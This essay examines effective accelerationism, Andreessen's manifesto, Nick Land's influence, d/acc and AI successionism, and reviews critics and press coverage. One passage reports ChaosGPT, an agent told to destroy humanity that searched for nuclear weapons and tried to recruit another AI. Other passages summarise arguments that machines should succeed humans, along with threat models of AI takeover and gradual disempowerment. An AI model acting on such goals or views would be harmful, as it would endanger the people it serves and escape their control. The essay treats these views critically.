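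An LED bulb gives the same light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so replacing every filament bulb in the world with an LED would move humanity down the scale. An accelerationist can answer that people will spend the savings on something else that uses energy, and people often do. But they wanted the light, and the energy was a means of getting it.

Separately from its thermodynamic argument, the *Notes* cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose two firms of equal size grow at 2 and 10 per cent a year. Their average growth rate is 6 per cent at first, but after a year the faster firm makes up more of the total, which raises the average by 0.15 of a percentage point. If the firms grow at 5 and 7 per cent, the average rises by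 less than 0.01 of a point. The *Notes* infers that regulation slows a society's learning, because it makes firms more alike and because officials work from crude models of a system nobody can fully observe.

This is a reasonable case for letting people experiment. It is a weaker case against regulation in general, because some regulation adds variety, as when a competition authority breaks up a monopoly. Fitness in Fisher's sense is also only a measure of how fast something multiplies, and a fraudulent lender may multiply faster than an honest one for years.

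### Must anyone obey the universe?

The *Notes* bases a programme on these tendencies, saying that effective accelerationists aim to follow the "will of the universe". A reader's comment below the post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that she die and feed the soil, and who spends the rest of the visit lecturing her on the nitrogen cycle. She would want to know why the nitrogen cycle should decide whether she gets treatment.

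In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum says that accelerationists respond to this objection by arguing that anyone who fights the universe will lose, rather than that the universe's direction is good. This would be sound practical advice if physics told us which side was going to win. But everything anyone does produces entropy, whether they are running a factory or sitting on the committee that closes it. The second law of thermodynamics holds whether AI development speeds up or stops, so regulating AI would not violate it.

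England has resisted such uses of his work. When Dan Brown's novel *Origin* used his theory to argue that God does not exist, England objected in the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that the language of physics cannot express everything worth saying about human life.

Verdon's admirers sometimes appeal to a different value, consciousness. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter answers the charge that Verdon would accept machines that kill everyone by saying he thinks a world with less consciousness is worth less than a world with more. Many people would agree, but this judgement doesn't come from thermodynamics. If unconscious machines used more energy than conscious ones, somebody would have to choose between energy use and consciousness. The *Notes* avoids this choice by asserting, without evidence, that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary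 disadvantage.

In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith distinguishes whether technology will keep advancing from whether it will benefit people. Someone can expect either one while thinking the other will happen only under the right policies. Smith is optimistic about both, with reservations, but thinks people have to work to bring them about.

### Andreessen's friendly machine

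*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), the most widely read accelerationist text, hardly mentions physics. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in dozens of AI companies. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counts 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and reads it as a creed.

Andreessen opens a section called "The Techno-Capital Machine" by crediting Land with the term and defining it as the "engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". In his account, the machine spirals upward without end because falling prices leave customers with money to spend, their spending creates demand for new products, and making those products takes more people and machines. This is Land's positive feedback loop, and Andreessen uses "accelerationism" to mean driving it deliberately.

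Andreessen then reverses Land's conclusion. Land described people as the temporary host of the techno-capital process. Andreessen writes that "the techno-capital machine works for us" and that it may be the most pro-human thing there is. He expects the human population to reach 50 billion or more and spread to other planets, and he insists that we will always be the masters of technology.

He supports this promise mainly with economics, citing an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create and the rest goes to everybody else. The estimate covers American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when nearly all production still needed workers, so it cannot establish how much the public would gain from an invention that replaced workers altogether.

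Andreessen says comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. This is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. But she needs him only because her hours are limited. If she could run a copy of herself for a dollar a day, he would have to type for less than that. The principle ensures that he can find something to trade, but not that he can live on what he gets for it.

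Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, in Ricardo's sense, but their work had become worth less than their feed. Andreessen could fairly reply that horses owned no shares and had no vote, and that wages have risen for most of the past three centuries. The vote would help everybody, including people without shares, but it is a political protection that works only if governments can still make the owners of machines share the proceeds. In his manifesto, Andreessen accepts a welfare system that protects the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income because, he says, it would turn people into "zoo animals".

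The good outcome Andreessen predicts depends on politics more than he admits. He calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Fortune (2023) was unconvinced, pointing out that his manifesto opens with "We are being lied to" and closes with a list of enemies, including "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "existential risk". He traces these to old ideas, many of them derived from communism. He also argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". By that reasoning, a safety test that delays a medical program by a month is a killing. But a test that stops a dangerous program from being sold would presumably save lives, which he does not consider.

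The final pages of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" list 56 "patron saints", including Land, Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Ada Lovelace and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The list also includes the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and the manifesto adapts a passage of his about beauty and struggle, replacing poetry with technology. Third Bit (2026) points to Marinetti's influence on Mussolini and Land's place in neoreaction, and presumes, probably correctly, that Andreessen knew what he was citing. But the manifesto also names authoritarianism as an enemy and says that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", which is incompatible with the views Land set out in *The Dark Enlightenment*.

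It also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that "the future is open, not predetermined", so everyone shares responsibility for it. This answers a common criticism of the movement. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Pam, 2025) cites a Techdirt article that accuses accelerationists of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". The charge fits the *Notes* fairly well, but Andreessen, at least in writing, thinks people could fail to build the future he wants, which is why he wrote a manifesto.

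| | Land | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | Techno-capital, as it turns into machine intelligence | Civilisation's capture and use of energy | Technology and economic growth |
| Who gains | Nobody in particular; intelligence grows for its own sake | Conscious intelligence, in any material | Everyone who buys goods and services |
| Do humans survive? | Not in the end | Possibly, though machines carry intelligence to the stars | Yes, in far greater numbers |
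| Democracy | A brake on the process | Hardly discussed | Worth defending against autocracies |
| The state | Small states run as companies | Should leave markets to adapt; competing "network states" look promising | Strong in defence, light on regulation |

### How much of this came from Land?

Two of the movement's founding texts, Andreessen's manifesto and the *Notes*, name Land. A footnote in the *Notes* says that he, too, emphasised capitalism as a form of intelligence. The *Notes* also says the movement aims to bring forward the "technocapital singularity". The phrase probably comes from Land, whose "Meltdown" opens with the Earth being captured by such a singularity.

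Shared ideas are weaker evidence of Land's influence than shared phrases, because the ideas had other sources. After Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence", he cites Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that prices gather knowledge no planner could collect. Land also draws on Hayek. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he compares the Austrian economists and says that for general spirit "Hayek is the guy". Andreessen and Land could therefore resemble each other without either having learned from the other. Farrell grants that Hayek might seem a surprising saint for this creed, since Hayek attacked what he called the religion of the engineers, but the title of Farrell's essay names Hayek as that religion's true prophet.

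Andreessen has also called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to a New Yorker article reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). He admires Land but, as the table shows, accepts little of his outlook. In October 2025 his firm released an episode of its podcast, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?". The subtitle suggests that the firm did not think its listeners already lived by Land's ideas. Most of the episode's announced subjects were home batteries, data centres and the electricity grid.

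People in Silicon Valley also told The New Yorker's reporter that more and more reading groups were taking up Land, though nobody has counted them. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic came to hear him in San Francisco early in 2026. But the industry had also chosen its course before these groups were reading him. DeepMind began in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, and OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that showed how much could be achieved through size alone, two years before the e/acc newsletter. OpenAI's founders said at the time that they were worried about superintelligence, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book on its dangers.

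*Effective obfuscation*, an essay by the engineer and writer Molly White in her newsletter Citation Needed, argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism put a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. This is a largely convincing account of why companies build AI, since investors wanted growth and disliked regulators long before 2022, but it explains less about how companies defend what they build. Land seems to have supplied some of the language for that defence, including the picture of markets and machines as one engine, which makes a rule for a single product look like an attack on progress in general.

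Land does not claim to have influenced the industry. When Compact asked how far his reach there extended, he said he had "no idea" and was in regular contact with nobody in it. He added that the question had the direction of cause wrong, since his ideas and the industry's had both come out of the process they describe. This answer is less modest than it sounds, because it implies that history itself is the source of his ideas.

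### The Californian inheritance

Torres traces the movement to older Californian groups, especially the transhumanists and the extropians. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. The extropians gathered around a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988, and later around a mailing list. They took their name from extropy, their word for the opposite of entropy, and Verdon's company is called Extropic. The extropians' principles in the early 1990s included boundless expansion, intelligent technology and "spontaneous order", a phrase of Hayek's.

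In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the mailing list writes that e/acc is mostly about AI for now but concerns "all the things we used to discuss", including nanotechnology, mind uploading and settling space. He also likes its libertarian slant.

Much of Andreessen's manifesto could have come from that list. Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 to oppose the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have evidence that it is safe. Andreessen names the precautionary principle among his enemies. His choice of patron saints suggests a similar outlook. About a third of the 56 are economists, most of them friendly to free markets, and two others, Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, helped found Wired.

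The two lineages also overlapped. Land reviewed Kelly's book *Out of Control* in 1994, according to Compact, and found in it the idea that everything happens from the bottom up. He quoted Hans Moravec, whom the extropians also read, on machines replacing people. The movement's opponents came from the same milieu, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Anyone who followed the list during that decade could have arrived at most of the *Notes* without reading Land's books.

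E/acc's post-humanism may owe more to Land than the rest of it does. The *Notes* says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", and compares people who want intelligence to stay human with people who thought the Sun went round the Earth. Bloomberg's Ellen Huet found this side of the movement "deeply unsettling". But Moravec had put forward similar ideas before Land, in a 1988 book, and felt much more warmly about our mechanical descendants than Land does.

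### What Land makes of them

Land has expressed support for effective accelerationism. His comments to Lê about a group of communists show why. The group wants to speed capitalism up because it expects capitalism to abolish work. Land disagrees with much of their theory, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". He doesn't mind that they expect a different outcome. By the same reasoning, Andreessen is an ally too, since someone who invests in AI to feed 50 billion people builds the same data centres as someone who expects the machines to discard us.

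Land and Silicon Valley's accelerationists also have enemies in common. In the same conversation, Lê proposed that social democracy, fascism and communism were all attempts to keep capitalism friendly to human beings, just as AI safety researchers try to keep machines friendly. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism were at least strongly analogous. Andreessen's list of enemies links the two in much the same way.

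Land and Silicon Valley's accelerationists disagree about progress. Andreessen's creed equates growth with progress. Land told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and called it a kind of high-speed entropy, meaning that institutions were falling apart faster than anyone could comprehend. The founders of e/acc regard entropy as a sign of success, so they might welcome that description.

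Critics who know Land's work tend to think that Silicon Valley has watered him down. Thomas Murphy described e/acc as "Nick Land diluted", and the podcast Acid Horizon subtitled its episode *Effective Accelerationism* "Nick Land for Tech Bros". The episode's guest, Mattie Colquhoun, who also published a post called *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) on the blog Xenogothic, has a different complaint. Colquhoun sees accelerationism as one name for a revolutionary feeling, and finds e/acc embarrassing because it has removed that feeling entirely. Colquhoun is speaking up for Mark Fisher and the CCRU here, since Land gave up on revolution long ago.

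The charge of dilution holds for Andreessen, who keeps Land's account of what drives acceleration but changes where it leads. It holds less well for Verdon, who accepts that machines may succeed us and differs from Land mainly in being more cheerful about it. Diluting a theory can also improve it. Andreessen predicts that ordinary people will be better off, which evidence could refute, whereas Land doesn't say who will benefit, so his theory can't be tested in the same way.

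It is less clear whether the accelerationists care about people in the meantime. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos as writing that giving to charity "is a waste" because a charity does not grow by itself as a company does, and that donors should invest in start-ups instead. The magazine objects that existing tools could do a great deal about poor healthcare and jammed roads. Donors can already buy drugs for children with malaria, for example, without waiting for a superintelligence.

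### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it causes harm, but he disagreed that all technology should be accelerated equally. Some inventions make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend, and he wanted people to build the defensive ones first. He called this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

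His examples include vaccines, filters and lamps that clean indoor air, secure software, and Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects three others. If better ventilation halves that number to 1.5, the outbreak still grows, but if quick tests halve it again to 0.75, the outbreak dies out without stay-at-home orders.

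Buterin's proposal is what cybernetics calls negative feedback. Land expects technology to wear down the human security system, whereas Buterin wants to use technology to build one, through the same markets and the same kind of engineers. If that works, it weakens the premise that acceleration always favours escape from control, because some of the technologies being accelerated would be means of control.

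Buterin recognizes two remaining difficulties. A program that finds holes in software for engineers to fix also finds them for attackers, so somebody has to decide who gets it first. And defences that stop a virus or a hacker might not stop a superintelligence. Buterin thought people might eventually have to merge with their machines, for example through brain implants, to avoid becoming pets, which is how he saw the humans in Banks's Culture.

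In January 2025 he went further, suggesting that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if strong evidence of danger appeared. He also described chips that would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Such a scheme needs treaties, inspectors and a good deal of trust. An accelerationist will object that it gives governments a terrible power. This is a serious objection, but it has force only if politics is far from obsolete.

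### After the slogan caught on

Effective accelerationism has no membership list or official programme, so nobody can say how many people belong to it. Signs from 2025 and 2026 suggest that its aims gained influence while the label became less provocative. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, the games entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name, and other technology executives looked forward to lighter regulation. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

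In an essay from the following months, roselyddon still called e/acc the most visible and influential kind of accelerationism, and described its followers as mostly young AI engineers in San Francisco. Andreessen kept promoting it. In August 2025 his firm posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a conversation whose summary traces e/acc to "thermodynamic roots" and doesn't mention Land. On New Year's Day 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a 2023 discussion of the manifesto. The movement is probably no longer producing many new ideas if it is reissuing old discussions.

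Verdon spent these years on hardware. In October 2025 his company, Extropic, presented its first test chips and claimed, based on simulations, that its designs could do certain AI tasks with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor needs. Cutting energy use seems at odds with his wish for civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, unless customers use the savings to run at least ten thousand times as much AI.

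The *Notes* had argued that nobody can steer a system as complex as a modern economy from the top. By August 2025, Andreessen's firm was helping to finance a political fund of more than $100 million to influence which politicians would write the rules for AI.

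## How have AI researchers, critics and the press received Land?

Investors who call themselves accelerationists now have allies in Washington. They also have opponents among AI safety researchers, some of whom list accelerationism as a danger. These researchers reason that a method for controlling powerful AI systems protects nobody if a person who has such a system prefers to leave it uncontrolled.

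### Accelerationism as a hazard

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made this argument early, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety. They divide the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and machines that escape control. They put accelerationism under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. Their example of someone releasing a dangerous AI is ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user built on OpenAI's language models in April 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit another AI system, but achieved nothing. Even so, the user had given the order within weeks of the tools becoming available. Hendrycks and his co-authors were also alarmed that some leading researchers regard machines as humanity's rightful heirs.

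"Malicious" describes ChaosGPT's user better than it does most accelerationists. Andreessen's manifesto promises people longer and richer lives, and a voter who thinks regulation delays cures isn't trying to kill anyone. Hendrycks treated the subject more carefully in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. On national security grounds, the paper rejects a policy of opposing all AI rules. A government that followed such a policy would not test whether new models could help people make weapons, and would let rivals buy the best chips.

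In *Gradual Disempowerment*, another 2025 paper, the Czech AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how people could lose control without anybody wanting it, which makes accelerationists look less important. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. If machines supply all three, that reason disappears, even though every minister or manager who replaced a person with a cheaper machine chose sensibly. This is close to Land's account of how mastery undoes itself, but Kulveit and his colleagues call the outcome a catastrophe and look for ways to measure and prevent it.

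Few safety researchers have written about Land himself, apart from Taylor in her review and the essayist who borrowed the name Pythia. Breitbart, an American right-wing site, claimed that neoreactionaries had grown by accident out of debates on LessWrong. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017) gives the claim some support, reporting that Michael Anissimov, a former media director of Yudkowsky's institute, left in 2013 and started a neoreactionary forum called MoreRight. But Yudkowsky has written, "I am actively hostile to neoreaction", and one former employee is weak evidence about the rest of the institute's staff.

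### Machines as heirs

Successionists consider it acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Even Yudkowsky began near this position. According to the magazine Arc, he was at first "on the side of the machines" and hoped that digital beings would replace people or merge with them and then spread across the galaxy. He later concluded that a superintelligence would not be good by default, and has spent most of his career warning about it.

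Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession" that people should not resist succession by AI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or can make it act as one, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power. He concluded that machines, or people augmented by machines, will take over.

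The last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power but does not guarantee it. Physicists do not command armies, and many of the most intelligent people in any country work for somebody else. The first step is true but incomplete, since governments can sometimes act together without a single authority over them, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

Sutton's advice not to resist sounds like Land's advice to cooperate with the process, but Sutton is much fonder of people. He compares the machines to children and thinks people could be proud of them, a consolation Land does not offer. Sutton also credits human success to cooperation between people with different aims, and infers that central control over the goals of AI systems would be as harmful as central control over people's. Land instead credits competition with everything worth having.

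Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds be free. When Musk asked how he could be sure such minds would not destroy everything people care about, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who thinks less of a being because of its species. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, describes a similar quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, in which Musk answered that he was pro-human. Neither account is Page's own. If they are accurate, his argument starts from fairness to machines, whereas Land never claims that machines have rights.

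Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who runs a market research firm, thinks people should give way only to a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future. It would need to have experiences of its own and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. In June 2025 he invited about a hundred guests to a San Francisco mansion to discuss what such a machine would be like. He also wants governments to coordinate to slow the AI race until somebody knows how to build one. Land would find this pointless, since he thinks nobody can choose the successor.

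### Consent and experience

Nearly everyone alive would bear the consequences if AI replaced humanity, and nobody has asked them about it. A researcher may accept her own death for the sake of better minds, but she has no right to accept death on other people's behalf.

Successionists can reply that nobody consents to historical change. Peasants did not vote for the steam engine, and every generation leaves the world to people whose values it would have disliked. This is a good reply if succession takes five hundred years and everybody lives out a normal life in the meantime, but not if machines push people aside within a few decades, because the people who never consented would then lose their own livelihoods or lives.

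Page's word "speciesist" raises the separate question of whether a more intelligent being matters more. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s by arguing that equal suffering counts equally in any species. On Singer's principle, a machine that can suffer has a claim on people's concern, but being more intelligent doesn't strengthen that claim, just as a chess champion's broken leg matters no more than his neighbour's. The principle therefore supports treating such machines kindly, but it doesn't give them a right to replace anyone.

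A machine may also be very intelligent and feel nothing. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. They found that none of them was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. The theories disagree with one another, so a successionist who pressed ahead would be gambling on which is right.

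Some would gamble on machine successors that may not be conscious. If a machine civilisation would contain a thousand times as many minds as there are people on Earth, with one chance in ten that they feel anything, and each conscious mind counts equally, its expected value is a hundred times that of humanity. But similar arithmetic also supports delay. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that galaxies last for billions of years, so even a ten-million-year delay would be worthwhile if it made the survival of intelligent life one percentage point more likely. If fifty years of research raised the chance of consciousness from one in ten to one in five, the expected value would double, and the delay would lose very little. Someone who cares about the successors therefore has a strong reason to want the restraints that accelerationists want to remove, which is roughly Faggella's position.

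At least one head of AI research at a large company rejects the idea of handing society over to AI. Wang, who moved from Scale AI to Meta in 2025, wrote on social media in late 2026 that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He asked the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. His post also announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", which suggests that the assumption is hard to give up.

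Kulveit's 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism" offers an explanation of why succession attracts people. Memetics studies how ideas spread by copying, much as genes do. An engineer who thinks of herself as a good person but also thinks her work might kill everybody is under strain. She can resign, decide that the danger is imaginary, or come to believe that replacing humanity would be good. Kulveit expects beliefs that relieve the strain to spread whether or not they are true. He says people can build a belief in succession from ideas already available to them, namely a low opinion of human beings, a high opinion of machines and a conviction that nobody can stop what is coming.

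Land's books contain all of these, which may help to explain why engineers have taken them up. But Kulveit deliberately doesn't address whether successionists are right. His method also applies to their opponents, since it can also be satisfying to believe that one is among the few who see the end coming.

### Demons on television

Land's sudden fame in the autumn of 2025 came more from talk of demons than from these arguments. In October Tucker Carlson interviewed Conrad Flynn, a writer and producer who studies the occult. Carlson held up a print-out of the numogram, a diagram of numbered zones that the CCRU used in its mythology. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* describes remembering the diagram from student days and at first taking the picture for an AI fake. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Flynn told Carlson, "We are building the demons from the Book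 of Revelation with AI", and attributed the view to Land.

Flynn also said that, according to legend, at least three or four demons had possessed Land. When Sobchak asked about this, Land answered that he meant possession philosophically. He said that thoughts reach people from outside and that no self produces all its own ideas. That much is reasonable, since people get most of their ideas from language, parents and books.

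Sobchak then asked about the "lemurs", the beings that the CCRU said haunt the living. "They're not metaphors", Land replied, and he placed his view close to Carlson's description of them as AIs travelling back from the future. As evidence, he told a story about a Canadian psychology professor whose students invented a religion, performed its rituals and began noticing unexplained coincidences. People who perform rituals together and expect something to happen usually notice coincidences, so the story can be explained without visitors from the future. Flynn got Land's theology wrong, but he exaggerated less than Land's more academic admirers would like.

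On a podcast in July 2025, Land said that language models do "stunningly well" at "all the squishy stuff", meaning sympathy and comfort, which people had expected machines to be bad at. He expects many people to use them as therapists, and thinks families will buy robots to look after elderly relatives because human care would bankrupt them.

His politics in these interviews are harder to reconcile with his theory. In October he debated Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian nationalist philosopher who shares his contempt for modern liberalism as "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster". Yet he told Sobchak that demographic change alarms him "because I like liberalism". He seems to distinguish the liberalism he likes, an English tradition of law, custom and limited power, from the one he despises, which offers everybody the same rights. He thinks the English tradition can absorb only immigrants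 who already want to live by it.

D'Ancona reports that Land calls himself a race realist and thinks a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election would be "an utter catastrophe" because of the immigration that would follow. Land has also posted that planetary civilisation will collapse in three years unless somebody settles "the women question". These opinions are ugly. They are also hard to reconcile with his remark to Sobchak that politics has become a performance, because someone who believed that would have little reason to fear an election.

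### An evening in San Francisco

The party at which Land met Yarvin early in 2026 was called "Nick Land Acknowledgement", a joke about the statements in which American institutions acknowledge the indigenous owners of their land. Wolf Tivy, who founded the magazine Palladium, hosted it and had asked that there be no alcohol or drugs. A guest told the reporter from VICE that the mansion belonged to David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney. Three balloons shaped like the number three were at the door, because 333 is the number of Choronzon, an occult demon of dispersion whom Land's readers associate with him.

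The guests included Max Novendstern, who founded the cryptocurrency Worldcoin with Sam Altman, and the podcaster Justin Murphy. The musician Grimes hesitated to approach Land through the crowd around him. He recognised her, and later that evening they took questions together beside a fire pit.

The New Yorker reported on Land's visit in February 2026. He spoke for about an hour on Gnostic Calvinism, simulation theory and cosmic despair, and Yarvin then joined him. Someone asked whether they still believed that "Cthulhu always swims left", a neoreactionary saying that societies always become more progressive. Land said that he didn't, and that he had never said it. The magazine also quoted him as saying that the world is "muddling through", which is surprisingly mild for the man who wrote "Meltdown".

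An evening like this shows that some people with money, and some who work at AI companies, find Land interesting and are happy to be seen with him, but not that he has changed what they do. Evidence of influence would be a product, an investment or a law that would have been different without his writing. VICE's reporter writes that Land's ideas "have started influencing the policies of the most powerful people on Earth", but names none. Murphy told him that the dissident right was probably over because it had achieved everything, and several guests were bored before the end.

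Il Giornale reports that Tivy advertised a follow-up to the party, a talk on 15 August 2026 at which he promised to declare war on the human race. He was to present what he calls xeno-humanism, which gives up humanity as a moral standard. So at least one well-connected host has adopted some of Land's ideas as well as the word "acceleration".

### What the press credits him with

In 2015 The Awl complained that articles on neoreaction paid so much attention to Yarvin that readers hardly heard of Land. Ten years later, the press often exaggerates Land's influence instead. D'Ancona quotes Land's denial that he shaped Silicon Valley, but still concludes that the people building the future "are listening to Nick Land". His argument relies on a joke that every self-respecting tech bro owns a well-thumbed *Fanged Noumena*.

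The Financial Times has named Land as an intellectual influence on the Trump administration. Spike's columnist traces the connection to Vice President JD Vance, who has read blogs of this kind, but doubts that any thinker has intellectual influence on the present government. Hui (2025) likewise writes in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* that the 2024 election brought neoreactionaries into the White House through Vance, who has close ties to Yarvin and Peter Thiel. Vance did work for one of Thiel's investment firms, take Thiel's money for a Senate campaign and cite Yarvin with approval, but none of these ties involves Land.

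Prospect once contrasted Land with Yarvin, who was said to have the ear of Trump's strategist Steve Bannon. But even Yarvin's access is uncertain. Politico's report of it relied on an unnamed source, and Yarvin told Vox the same day that the idea was "preposterous". The French political scientist Asma Mhalla claims in a recent book that Yarvin got his ideas from Land, but Il Giornale's reviewer points out that he did not.

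Other writers misreport what Land thinks because they take the word "accelerationist" to mean one thing. Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, observes that it has become a catch-all label for groups that share little beyond a taste for destruction. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, for example, asserts that left-wing and right-wing accelerationists alike want to replace democracy with a totalitarian order. Srnicek and Williams do not want this. Land does want to get rid of democracy, but in favour of Patchwork, not a totalitarian state. The same article claims that Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light*, the source of the word, was not popular in his lifetime, although it won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, in 1968.

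### Who owns the machines?

Noys and Negarestani quarrel with Land's philosophy. Other critics on the left think he distracts attention from the people who own the technology.

In the Viewpoint essay, Shuja Haider argues that Land's ideas are more familiar than they look. In his account, people who believe that markets reward merit already suspect that the rich and the poor deserve their positions, and Land's "hyper-racism" extends this suspicion by treating success as a genetic quality. Haider even gives Land some credit for admitting an implication that polite believers in meritocracy avoid. He finds the company-state equally familiar, since Trump promised to run the country as he had run his company, and Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1887 about running government on business lines.

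This explains why Land's conclusions shock some readers less than they should. But people who believe in reward for merit need not reach the same conclusions. A person can think that a good surgeon should earn more than a bad one without thinking that surgical skill is inherited, let alone that it belongs to some races.

Haider also objects to the picture of AI as an invader from outside. His counter-example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan taught it to deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. He also cites ProPublica, which found that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In both cases the machine's behaviour came from people and their records. Haider concludes that the urgent questions are who owns existing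 machines and who builds them, and he calls the outlook of those people "openly totalitarian". His evidence for this last claim is mainly a few famous men, but most technology company employees who donated in the 2016 election gave to Democrats.

Haider compares Land's theory with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that alarmed some readers of LessWrong in July 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes simulated copies of everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. "For Land, the Basilisk was already here", Haider writes. But the basilisk relies on deliberate threats, whereas in Land's account people serve techno-capital because they are paid to.

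The social theorist Alberto Toscano is warier of paying so much attention to ideas. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) focuses on infrastructure, above all the software that Palantir sells to armies, police forces and immigration authorities, though he admits the temptation to over-emphasise what the technology industry's right wing says. Governments of both the centre and the right bought such systems, and after Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, began describing his products as progressive. In the bianet interview *AI’s 'ontology layer' is being seamlessly integrated into colonial fascist rule*, Toscano says that liberals and centrists would keep building the same systems even if the "cheerleaders of supremacy and human obsolescence" lost influence.

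If Toscano is right, refuting Land would change very little. His evidence is also a problem for Land's view, because these systems make states better at finding and detaining people. A government with a complete database of its residents has not yet lost control of events to techno-capital.

Some critics treat talk of superintelligence as advertising. A Spike columnist grants that Land was right about capital as a force beyond any individual's control, but finds the result more dreary than apocalyptic, with bad jobs, weak labour protection and AI companies investing in one another. The columnist argues that firms hide behind the fantasy of inevitability, and that fascination with Land obscures ordinary exploitation. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX told investors during its June 2026 share offering that the industry was about to create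 artificial general intelligence. She compares this belief to a cult's, and objects that mainstream debate treats its conclusions as settled facts to which people "can only adapt".

Her complaint about inevitability applies to Land as much as to SpaceX. But she describes the machine these people expect as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, while most AI researchers mean one that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people do, which a company could build without a miracle. Toscano makes a similar point using Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which devotes 92 of its 300 pages to risk factors, including the risk to humanity's existence. He takes this as a sign that talk of doom has become standard in the industry. But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so a prospectus is weak evidence that the warnings are a sales pitch.

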